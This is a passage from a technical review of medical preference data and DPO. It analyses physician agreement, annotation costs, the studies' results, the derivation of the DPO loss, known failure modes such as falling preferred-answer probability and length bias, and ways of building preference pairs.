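The calculation fails when a pair has no single right answer. Two studies show how widely physicians' agreement can vary. In *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026), physicians marked the wrong steps in chains of medical reasoning, many of which contained deliberately inserted errors such as an invented test result. Where two physicians marked the same case independently, they agreed on 84.7% of steps (kappa 0.69). In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin et al., 2026), 25 physicians judged 50 dilemmas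 with two reasonable options each, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. Kappa was 0.24, and in 24 of the dilemmas neither option received more than 70% of the votes.

Both results follow partly from the studies' designs, since one team planted mistakes and the other selected cases where values conflict. Agreement on ordinary medical questions falls somewhere between the two. The low kappa in the second study doesn't mean the physicians were careless. A majority vote would record a 13 to 12 split over involuntary treatment as an ordinary preference, and training on it could lead a model to give every patient the majority's answer.

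Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, investigated why such splits occur. Three psychiatrists practised with a shared scale for 90 minutes, then each rated eight qualities of 360 chatbot answers to invented mental health messages. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between answers rather than between raters. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor.

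The experts disagreed most about whether an answer was clear about the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of answers a 2 out of 5 because they almost never said that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2 in 96% of cases, so an average of 3 would represent neither view.

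A direct comparison of two answers would have hidden this dispute. If neither answer includes a disclaimer that it comes from an AI, the strict psychiatrist's objection applies equally to both and doesn't affect the choice. The psychiatrist would strongly prefer an answer with the disclaimer to one without it.

Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was high on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous. The difference was small, however. Ratings of answers that might support suicidal thoughts deviated by 0.60 points on average, compared with 0.46 for answers about ADHD. A sample of three psychiatrists is also too small to show how common such disagreements are. In HealthBench, a physician's general strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, perhaps because the physicians judged whether an answer met a specific criterion rather than scoring a broad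 quality. They still disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

*What Users Cannot See* (2026) found a similar spread in agreement within one study of emotional support. Two experts agreed well on how much a reply soothed the user, but far less on how much it endorsed the user. They rated only 60 replies in common, so these estimates of agreement are imprecise.

| Study | Judgement | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
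| Zheng and colleagues | Which reasoning steps are wrong | 2 physicians | Kappa 0.69 |
| *What Users Cannot See* | How far a reply soothes, reframes or endorses | 2 experts | Kappa 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Which of two answers is better | 3 physicians | Kappa 0.47 |
| Chandak and colleagues | Which of two reasonable options to recommend | 25 physicians | Kappa 0.24 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Eight qualities of a mental health answer | 3 psychiatrists | Intraclass correlation 0.09 to 0.30 |

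These numbers support only a rough ranking because the intraclass correlation and kappa are different measures, and kappa falls when nearly all answers get the same label. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports this effect for two small models whose answers were mostly wrong.

### Settling disagreements

A developer can separate errors from differences of judgement by asking the dissenting physician for a reason. A physician who overlooked an allergy or remembered an old dose will usually change their vote when someone points it out. One who prefers to send more patients to hospital probably won't, and pressing them would only make them vote against their own judgement. Jafari and colleagues warn that long calibration sessions can have this effect.

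Published guidelines can settle some disputes. *Position* (2026) used a language model and manual checks to review the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, a companion to HealthBench. Of the 985 clinical criteria, 881 had support in the relevant guideline and 28 contradicted it. The guidelines did not address another 67, and stated that evidence or consensus was lacking on the remaining 9. A physician can have good reasons to depart from a guideline, but a reviewer should know when this has happened.

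Lyu and colleagues required two physicians to agree on each rubric. The first reviewed GPT-5.1's draft of 7 to 20 criteria, flagging errors, ambiguities and omissions, and the second checked the changes. If they disagreed, the rubric went through another round of review. They accepted 75.3% of rubrics after one round, 15.4% after two and 9.3% after three. This process suits criteria that are wrong or vague, but when the physicians' values differ, it tends to leave whatever wording both can accept.

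Zheng and colleagues adopted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and they dropped 1,600 cases that failed this test. The rule catches careless edits, but it also removes cases where the physician had knowledge the models lacked, and those may be the most valuable ones to train on.

### Hours and money

*ClinAlign*'s 111 physicians worked 632.2 hours at $24 an hour, for a total of $15,172.80, or 5.4 minutes and $2.16 per question. That is surprisingly little, because each question needed three comparisons and an average of 1.34 rounds of rubric review by two physicians, or about 5.7 tasks. If the total covers all of them, each task took less than a minute on average.

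On MedArena, clinicians took a median of 55 seconds and an average of 2.5 minutes per comparison. Bologna's physicians took about 4 minutes to rate one short answer on three qualities, and nearly 8 minutes to rate one sentence by sentence. Lyu's physicians therefore seem to have worked fast, especially when they had to read a long rubric, and haste may explain some of their disagreement.

At Bologna's rate of $25 an hour, one whole-answer rating costs $1.66. Having three physicians rate both answers in a pair would cost about $10, nearly five times *ClinAlign*'s figure. Sentence-level ratings cost $3.19 each, but rating three sentences instead of six takes half the time, and the results correlated above 0.8 with those from the full version.

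Wages matter more than any of these refinements. At $150 an hour, *ClinAlign*'s 632 hours would cost about $95,000.

### What the physicians' work added in training

Lyu and colleagues first tested whether supervised fine-tuning was enough. They divided HealthBench into 3,000 training questions and 2,000 test questions. They gave GPT-5.1 the official criteria and had it write three answers to each training question, then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on the 9,000 answers. The model's score on the training questions rose from 41.3% to about 52% and levelled off after one pass through the data. Its score on the test questions fluctuated without lasting improvement.

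They conclude that SFT memorises the rubrics and doesn't generalise. This is plausible, but the pilot used one small model and one set of training settings. They also didn't run SFT on the 7,034 questions they later used for reinforcement learning, so they never compared the two methods on the same data.

The main experiment used GRPO, with another language model judging how well each answer met its rubric. The table shows the scores of the 4-billion-parameter model. The last two columns come from LLMEval-Med, a Chinese test built from health records and expert-written cases.

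| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench | Medical reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Physician-edited | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| From general principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| From principles, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

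On HealthBench Hard, the unedited drafts gained 16.0 points and the edited rubrics gained 17.7. Editing mattered more on the full HealthBench, where it added 4.1 points, and on medical reasoning, where the drafts produced no gain and the edited rubrics gained 6.9 points. But on safety and ethics, the drafts did better by 3.6 points. This is evidence against Lyu and colleagues' claim that physicians' supervision made safety-critical behaviour more consistent. The table gives no margins of error, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

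The physicians influenced even the drafts, because GPT-5.1 had access to their preferred answers when it wrote them. The comparison therefore measures the value of editing, but not the value of the physicians' choices. To measure the value of those choices, the researchers would have needed rubrics drafted from the users' choices or without any choices.

Physician review had a clearer benefit in Zheng's study, where the task was to find errors. A model trained on physician-reviewed labels detected a larger share of the wrong steps than one trained on unreviewed labels (by 6.55 percentage points) and raised false alarms on fewer sound reasoning chains (2.1% versus 5.6%). Having physicians correct factual labels seems to help more reliably than having them refine a list of criteria.

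The principles in the last two rows came from the rubrics. A clustering program grouped similar criteria, GPT-5.1 summarised each group, and physicians refined the results into 119 general principles, such as telling a patient when to seek emergency care. GPT-5.1 could then write rubrics for new questions without a physician. On the original questions, these rubrics did about as well as the edited ones, except in reasoning. Adding 16,872 questions raised the score on HealthBench Hard by a further 2.8 points. With this larger set, a 30-billion-parameter model rose from 15.0 to 33.4, just above the 31.6 scored by o3, a 2025 OpenAI model.

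With the amount of training held constant, scores on HealthBench Hard rose steadily as the number of different training questions grew from 1,000 to 20,000, and most of the gain came before 5,000. For a developer with a fixed budget, this favours covering more questions over perfecting each rubric.

Two details complicate this advice. The main runs usually stopped improving within 20 training steps, with a batch size of 64. If that means 64 questions per step, they had used about 1,280 questions by then, less than a fifth of those the physicians labelled. HealthBench also grades answers against lists of criteria, so training a model on such lists prepares it for that kind of grading. The unchanged reasoning score after training on the drafts suggests that some of the improvement came from covering expected points.

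### Preference and safety in the MOOVE data

Even when qualified, careful physicians agree on which answer they prefer, their reasons may be unrelated to safety. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens, using data from MOOVE, a platform on which clinicians evaluate medical answers. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons of answers from 13 models, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on each of several qualities, including harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 or −2 counts as a failure, meaning the answer could mislead or endanger someone.

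Suppose a patient taking warfarin, a blood thinner, asks what to take for a sore knee. Answer A suggests paracetamol and explains some exercises. Answer B suggests ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin. A clinician prefers A, and rates A +1 for harmlessness and B −2. The chosen answer's rating minus the rejected answer's is +3, so the clinician chose the safer answer. If B had also suggested paracetamol but without the exercises, both might score +1, and the difference would be zero. If the clinician had chosen the ibuprofen answer for its clear layout while still rating it −2, the difference would be −3, and the choice would contradict the clinician's safety rating.

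Elhassan and colleagues report two rates for the 5,168 comparisons with complete data. The safety contradiction rate is the share in which the clinician rated the chosen answer worse than the rejected one. The safety non-informativeness rate includes both these contradictions and ties.

| Quality | Chosen answer better | Tied | Chosen answer worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
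| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

The paper's figures support a narrower claim than its conclusion that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. When clinicians saw a difference in harmlessness between two answers, they preferred the safer one 93% of the time (54 out of 58). When they saw a difference in accuracy, they preferred the more accurate one 97% of the time. Ties make up most of the 46% non-informativeness rate, and many of them may be pairs in which both answers were safe.

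The 4.0% could also be too low. The same clinician chose the preferred answer and gave the ratings, and someone who has just chosen an answer may rate it generously to be consistent. Using separate raters would be a fairer test.

The paper also examines what best predicts a clinician's choice. It fits one model to differences in safety (harmlessness and accuracy) and another to what it calls surface features (length, clarity and completeness). Each model gets a pseudo-$R^2$, where 0 means it predicts no better than a model without those features and 1 means it predicts perfectly. The surface features model scored 0.588 and the safety model 0.551, which the paper presents as surface features slightly outweighing safety.

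This comparison is weaker than it looks because completeness is hardly a surface feature in medicine, where an answer that omits a warning sign is both incomplete and unsafe. The surface features and safety ratings also overlap heavily, since all the features together reach only 0.731. Adding the surface features to the safety ratings improves the score by about 0.18, and adding the safety ratings to the surface features improves it by about 0.14. Both clearly matter, but the data give little evidence about which matters more.

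The paper's broadest claim is about whole models. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, ranked first by preference but failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked second, and 6.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked near the bottom. One figure gives a rank correlation of −0.64 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the correlation across the 12 models in the results table is close to zero.

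Even a zero correlation is hard to interpret, because the models answered different questions. Five of them also had to read images of electrocardiograms (ECGs), on which 86.9% of answers failed for accuracy. Those five have overall accuracy failure rates between 26% and 42%, while none of the other seven exceeds 18.4%. The ECGs probably explain much of the difference. Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge that the table does not compare the models fairly. The same problem limits what it can show about preference.

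The harmlessness failure rates are also inconsistent. They are 22.0% for short case descriptions and 36.9% for long ones, yet no model in the main table fails more than 18.0% of the time. A higher rate for long cases is believable, since they give a model more to overlook, but the mismatch with the main table needs an explanation.

The paper's remedy is to reverse a preference whenever the clinician rated the rejected answer higher for harmlessness or accuracy, and then recalculate the ranking. In the warfarin example, a vote for the ibuprofen answer would become a vote for the paracetamol one. But the winning answer can still be harmful. If a clinician rates two answers −2 and −1 on both qualities, the second wins whichever one the clinician preferred, even though it is also a failure.

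The best reason to collect ratings as well as choices is that a Bradley–Terry reward only measures how much better one answer is than another, so it has no point below which an answer is unacceptable. GPT-OSS could win most of its comparisons and still fail on harmlessness in almost one in five ratings.

### What to record

A record of the warfarin comparison might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
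|---|---|
| Question and answers | Full text, with the models' names hidden from the rater and the order of display |
| Choice | A (options: A, B, tie, neither) |
| Confidence | High |
| Harmlessness | A +1, B −2 |
| Accuracy | A +1, B −1 |
| Main reason | Drug interaction: ibuprofen with warfarin |
| Source | Name and date of the guideline, or "clinical judgement" |
| Missing information | Kidney function, other medicines |
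| Rater | Anonymous code, specialty, country |
| Time taken | 95 seconds |
| Other raters | Each vote and reason, kept separately |

Keeping the individual votes lets a developer train only on unanimous pairs, or give split ones less weight. The rater's country should also be recorded, because guidelines and available drugs differ between countries. Recording the date of the guideline lets the developer find the affected pairs when the advice changes, without asking physicians to judge every pair again.

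Recording all of this for every pair would be slow. A developer could ask every rater for the choice, the main reason and the two harmlessness ratings, and request the source and missing information only when raters disagree or an answer scores below zero. The harmlessness ratings should be the last thing to cut, because a developer can't reconstruct them from the choices and could later use them to design a reward in which serious harm overrides an answer's other merits.

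## Training on preference pairs with DPO

DPO trains the policy on preference pairs by reducing a loss, a number that gets smaller as the policy fits the recorded choices better. The loss follows from the RLHF objective in a few lines of algebra, which also explain two of DPO's common failures.

### From a reward to a loss

Let $x$ be a question and $y$ an answer. The policy, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the probability that the model answers $x$ with $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. The reference model's probability for the same answer is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

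$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward $r$ of the answers the policy writes. The second is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, multiplied by $\beta$, a positive number that the developer chooses. A large $\beta$ penalizes drift from the reference model heavily.

Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result, that the best policy for this goal is

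$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. $Z(x)$ is the sum of those products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\pi^*$ defined this way, the quantity to maximise equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

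In the emphysema example, suppose the reference model gives the doctor's answer a probability of 40% and the hedge 60%, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, the products are 0.4 × 2.72 = 1.09 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the best policy gives the doctor's answer a probability of 64%. With $\beta = 0.3$, that probability rises to 95%.

$Z(x)$ is easy to compute for two answers and impossible for the astronomical number that a language model could write. DPO avoids it by rearranging the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy:

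$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the question. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same question, so the term cancels. Write $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, and put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$. An answer's log-ratio, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, compares its probability under the two models. If $h_w$ is the log-ratio of $y_w$ and $h_l$ is that of $y_l$, the modelled probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ is

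$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad m = \beta\,(h_w - h_l)$$

The number $m$ is the margin.

The loss for the pair is $-\log P$, using the natural logarithm, and training reduces its average over all pairs.

### A worked example

Suppose the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one. The preferred answer is then 7.4 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, and the rejected answer is 0.37 times as probable. With $\beta = 0.3$, the margin is 0.3 × (2 + 1) = 0.9, which gives a modelled preference probability of about 0.71 and a loss of about 0.34. At the start of training both log-ratios are zero, so the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69 for any $\beta$.

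The table shows the same pair with other values of $\beta$ and with the policy's two log-ratios swapped.

| $\beta$ | Right way round: probability | Loss | Wrong way round: probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 1.24 |
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

DPO weights each pair's gradient by $\beta(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability the model assigns to the recorded preference. At $\beta = 0.3$, the weight is 0.09 for the pair the model ranks correctly and 0.21 for the pair it ranks incorrectly, so training concentrates on the model's mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

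A larger $\beta$ also lets the policy fit a preference with less drift. To reach a probability of 0.71, the two log-ratios must differ by 9 when $\beta$ is 0.1, but only by 0.9 when $\beta$ is 1.

DPO measures how a pair is ordered relative to the reference model. A gap of 3 means the preferred answer has gained on the rejected one by a factor of 20. If the SFT model made the rejected answer 100 times as probable as the preferred one, the rejected answer is still five times as probable after training, even though the loss is low.

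### Choosing the settings

Training starts from the SFT model. If there is none, Rafailov and colleagues first train one on the preferred answers.

Many developers set $\beta$ to 0.1. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) searched over settings for an 8-billion-parameter model that judges legal answers. A $\beta$ of 0.1 worked best, while at 0.01 the model lost some of its ability to follow instructions. *Antislop* (2025) used DPO to stop a model from using 1,000 overused expressions. At a higher $\beta$ of 1, the writing lost less than 1% of its quality, but the model dropped only 74.7% of the expressions. Lower values made the writing markedly worse. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), 0.2 was best by a small margin.

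The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, varies much more between studies. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, used rates between 0.00000007 and 0.000001. For the legal model, training was too slow at 0.000005 and unstable at 0.00005. Copying a published value is therefore risky. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, 2026) reports a systematic search in which the best learning rate changed with model size, and settings that worked on one dataset did not carry over to another. Short trial runs narrowed down the choices with little compute.

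The right number of passes through the data depends partly on how much data there is. Olmo 3's developers made one pass over 150,000 to 260,000 pairs and found that performance rose and then fell, with a peak that differed between tasks. The legal model did best with three passes. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) had 264,806 pairs and usually got slightly better results from a subset. Expert datasets are far smaller and may need several passes, but one infertility model collapsed when DPO went on for longer.

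Mahadik also found that the loss on held-out pairs was only weakly related to results on the tasks that mattered. A developer who picks the settings with the lowest loss may therefore pick a poor model. Preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs with a positive margin, shows how often training has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. Like the loss, it can look good even when the policy still favours the rejected answer, if that answer was much more likely before training. It is better to save the model at intervals and choose the version with the best accuracy on held-out questions from the intended task. The log should also include the average length of the answers the model generates and the separate probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, since the margin doesn't show these.

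### When the preferred answer becomes less probable

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 differ by 3, just as +2 and −1 do, so the loss is again 0.34. But the preferred answer now has only 37% of the probability that the reference model gave it, and the rejected answer has 2% of the probability that the reference model gave that one.

DPO often lowers the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answer. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers in which this happened, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same drop on questions outside the training set.

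The lost probability has to go to other answers. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) examined where it goes by training models to agree or disagree with a single statement in one word. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 and raised that of "Yes". Training it to prefer "Yes" to "No" also lowered the probability of "Yes", but most of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

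Their explanation is based on how a model stores words, as long lists of numbers that are similar for similar words. DPO moves the model towards "No" and away from "Never". The negative meaning the two words share largely cancels, and the remaining difference can point towards "Yes". For whole answers, the preferred answer's probability falls further when the model's internal representations of the two answers are more similar. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this as a spillover between answers with similar meanings.

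Razin and colleagues then tried to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. For over 70% of the requests, both answers in the pair were refusals, one slightly better than the other. DPO on these pairs instead lowered the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Medical pairs could have the same weakness. If both answers tell a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and the physicians preferred the clearer one, training might shift probability to an answer that leaves out the ambulance. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment covered only refusals.

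A fall in the probability of a recorded answer is not always harmful. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) argues that a policy learning a broad preference has to spread its probability over many good answers, so any one recorded answer becomes less likely. This is plausible for advice on living with diabetes, which a doctor could phrase in hundreds of ways, but much less reassuring for a drug dose. To tell whether the fall is harmful, the developer has to read what the model now writes in place of the recorded answer.

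**Adding an SFT term.** The most common remedy adds an ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The extra term rises whenever the preferred answer becomes less probable, so the policy can no longer improve the loss without penalty by making both answers less probable. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tested five weights for this term, from 0.01 to 0.5, and 0.03 performed best on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares chat answers.

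The effect of adding the SFT term varies by model. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), it raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on an earlier version of AlpacaEval from 91.7% to 93.5%, but lowered Mistral-7B's from 94.7% to 92.2% and OLMo-7B's from 79.6% to 66.5%. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that with such a term, the probability of the preferred answers held nearly steady, but the model still lost ability on some tasks.

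**Removing similar pairs.** In the refusal experiment, adding the SFT term prevented the fall in refusals, but training on only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least similar in the model's internal representations raised refusals by more. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept. Discarding at least 85% of the pairs wastes little money if a program labelled them, but much more if physicians did. A developer who plans to use expert labels would do better to filter the pairs before paying for the labels.

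DPOP adds a penalty to the DPO loss when the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Cal-DPO ties the implied rewards to fixed values so that the preferred answer's reward can't fall. IPO replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared loss whose target is a fixed gap of $1/(2\beta)$ between the log-ratios, which stops the gap from growing without limit. But IPO doesn't control whether the two answers' probabilities rise or fall, and Razin and colleagues saw preferred answers become less likely under IPO too.

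### Why longer answers gain an advantage

A model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word), and an answer's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Suppose training makes every token about 2% more probable than under the reference model, which adds 0.02 per token. A 100-token answer then has a log-ratio of 2, and a 300-token answer has a log-ratio of 6. With $\beta = 0.3$, the longer answer's implied reward is higher by 1.2, so the modelled probability that it is preferred is 77%, even though the policy has learned nothing about which answer is better. Words that make no clinical difference also count towards the sum.

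If raters tend to choose longer answers, this effect grows. The resulting bias is hard to spot in the training data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding that DPO's implied reward was only weakly related to length on the training pairs but substantially related to it on answers the trained model wrote.

Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer. Both answers in the example then get 0.02, and the advantage disappears, as *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, explains. Dividing also makes the log-ratios much smaller, so $\beta$ has to be larger. Limite 1B and Olmo 3 both used $\beta = 5$. In a 250-token answer, this gives each token a weight of 0.02, a fifth of its weight in plain DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, so $\beta$ values from the two methods are not comparable.

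*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) credits length normalisation with shorter answers and more stable training. Its effect on quality is less clear. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, a length-normalised version of DPO with an extra regularising term scored within 0.4 points of plain DPO on two models and 1.6 points higher on a third. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), adding normalisation to a related method significantly lowered its results on two chat tests.

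Other length corrections can overshoot or fail. *BA-DPO* (2026) compares several of them on pairs judged by real annotators. R-DPO, which penalises length directly, removed 77 to 89% of the extra length that DPO added, but the policy then favoured the shorter answer. SamPO, which counts the same number of tokens from each answer, produced longer answers than plain DPO. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the automatic judge ranked the methods in order of answer length, so its scores can't show which correction best preserved quality.

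A correction that treats all extra length as bias could also train a medical model to leave out a list of warning signs.

### How much the choice of variant matters

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared plain DPO with 19 variants on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each method was trained five times, using the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, data and code. Two variants in the table, ORPO and SimPO, work without a reference model. ORPO combines SFT and preference training in one loss, and SimPO compares responses by their average log probability per token.

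| Method | Problem it addresses | Accuracy | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Falling preferred answer | 53.9% | +4.1 |
| DPOP | Falling preferred answer | 53.6% | +3.9 |
| IPO | Unlimited margin | 52.4% | +2.6 |
| Cal-DPO | Falling preferred answer | 52.2% | +2.4 |
| DPO | | 49.8% | |
| SimPO | Length | 38.2% | −11.5 |

No variant was significantly better than DPO after a correction for 19 comparisons. Li concludes that developers can safely use plain DPO, but the data are too noisy to fully support this. Five runs can't reliably detect a difference of a few points when plain DPO's own results vary by more than two points, and the gains for ORPO and DPOP would have been significant without the correction. In two other parts of the study, DPO averaged 49.1% and 51.2%. The results do rule out a large, dependable improvement from any of these losses on this task.

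SimPO may have failed because of its settings. Li ran it with $\beta = 0.1$, a fiftieth of the value that Olmo 3's developers used for their length-normalised loss. Yet at 7 billion parameters, with the same settings, SimPO came first with 85.8%, ahead of DPO's 83.9%, partly because it formatted its answers more reliably. The best variant on a small model therefore may not be the best on a larger one.

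Plain DPO is a reasonable start for a medical developer, who can use the training logs to check whether the probability of preferred answers is falling or the model's answers are getting longer. The developer can then add an SFT term to address the first problem or length normalisation to address the second, and compare the results on held-out clinical questions. Performance on mathematics problems with one right answer is a poor guide to which loss preserves a well-judged warning.

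### Choosing the next step in a diagnosis

The two answers in a pair can also be single steps in a longer piece of reasoning. *DxDirector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to train a 7-billion-parameter model that conducts a diagnosis from the patient's first complaint. At each step, the model writes out its thinking and then writes a question. It answers medical knowledge questions itself and passes requests for an examination or laboratory test to a physician, who enters the result.

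The team began with Llama-2-7B, continued its pretraining on medical text, and then used SFT on 10,178 exam cases that GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024, had rewritten as step-by-step diagnoses. The DPO stage used 2,000 of the cases. At each step, the model wrote three possible continuations, and each received a reward according to how the diagnosis turned out:

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} 10/\gamma & \text{if the final answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

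where $\gamma$ is the number of requests to the physician. Suppose one continuation leads to the correct diagnosis with two requests, another to the correct diagnosis with five, and a third to a wrong diagnosis with one. Their rewards are 5, 2 and 0. Every two continuations with different rewards form a pair, so this step yields three pairs. The best continuation then becomes part of the case, and the process repeats at the next step. This produced 23,608 training samples. The loss was the ordinary DPO loss, applied to the written thinking because the choice of question follows from it. The learning rate was 0.0000005, about a twentieth of the rate for SFT.

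The preferences between these steps come from a rule that puts a correct diagnosis first and saving a physician's time second. No clinician compared any of the steps. DPO uses only the order of the rewards, so a preference for two requests over five counts as much as one for a correct diagnosis over a wrong one.

The rule can conflict with good practice. A physician who suspects heartburn may still order an electrocardiogram, because missing a heart attack would be far worse than an unnecessary test. If the answer is heartburn, the path without the test earns the higher reward. A lucky guess after one request also earns a higher reward than careful reasoning that reaches the same answer after three. Xu and colleagues handle danger separately with a GPT-4o monitor that stops the model and calls a physician when it detects a high-risk condition. On 500 cases altered to include such risks, it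 caught 98.6% of them. But the monitor relies on what is already in the record, so it can't protect patients whose danger only the omitted test would have revealed.

The finished model was more accurate than the larger general models in the comparison:

| Test | DxDirector | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| RareArena (rare diseases) | 36.2% | o3-mini, 33.0% |
| Difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 38.4% | GPT-4o, 30.8%; physicians, 32.5% |
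| ClinicalBench (hospital cases) | 63.5% | DeepSeek-R1, 47.3% |

It made about three requests per case, while the general models made four to eight and the medical ones up to about ten. Between 97 and 98% of its requests matched something in the specialists' case report.

The models compared with DxDirector all date from early 2025 or before, and they were given only a prompt explaining the procedure that DxDirector had been trained on. GPT-4o played the physician and took its results from the case report. Because the report already contains the tests that specialists thought worth doing, a short diagnostic process looks safer than it is. Xu and colleagues also tested the model on the records of 160 hospital inpatients, and report that its diagnosis could replace the specialist's in 60 to 75% of cases in six departments. A GPT-4o-based agent made that judgement, and physicians reviewed a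 tenth of the cases.

The main results also leave out the model's performance before DPO. SFT had already taught it to work in steps and ask for tests, so we don't know how much DPO added. The low number of requests is the result most likely to come from DPO, because the reward targets it directly.

In the same design, specialists could compare the three continuations at the steps where a mistake is most dangerous, and prefer the one that orders the electrocardiogram. The outcome rule could still label the routine steps, and the loss would stay the same.

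## Building pairs that differ in substance and not in style

As is common for preference data in medicine, no clinician compared the steps in DxDirector's pairs. Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) say in *CheXalign* that collecting radiologists' preferences at scale is prohibitively expensive. But public collections already hold hundreds of thousands of reports that radiologists wrote in their normal work. A developer can use one of these reports as the preferred answer and then needs only a worse answer to pair with it.

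DPO learns from every difference between the two answers. If the preferred reports are both more accurate and shorter, the model can reduce its loss just by writing shorter reports.

### Five ways to build a pair

Suppose a chest X-ray shows an opacity, a patch whiter than healthy lung, in the left lung. The table shows five ways to turn this case into a preference pair.

| Construction | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | What the model can learn |
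|---|---|---|---|
| Reference text against model output | "Left lung opacity." | "The image shows an opacity, which appears to be in the right lung." | The correct side, but also brevity |
| Ranked samples | The model's answer that scores highest against the reference | Its answer that scores lowest | Whatever the scoring program favours |
| Inserted error | "Left lung opacity." | "Right lung opacity." | The correct side |
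| Corrupted image | "Left lung opacity," with the original image | The same words, with noise over the left lung | To base the answer on the image |
| Corrected model output | "The image shows an opacity, which appears to be in the left lung." | The same sentence with "right" | The correct side, in the model's usual style |

*LDP* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of colonoscopy reports. Endoscopists wrote the preferred reports, and the model wrote the rejected ones before any fine-tuning. Physicians gave the finished model's reports an average score of 7.2 out of 10, compared with 6.7 after SFT alone. This is weak evidence of better diagnosis, because the published breakdown covers only four cases and a fifth of the score was for terminology.

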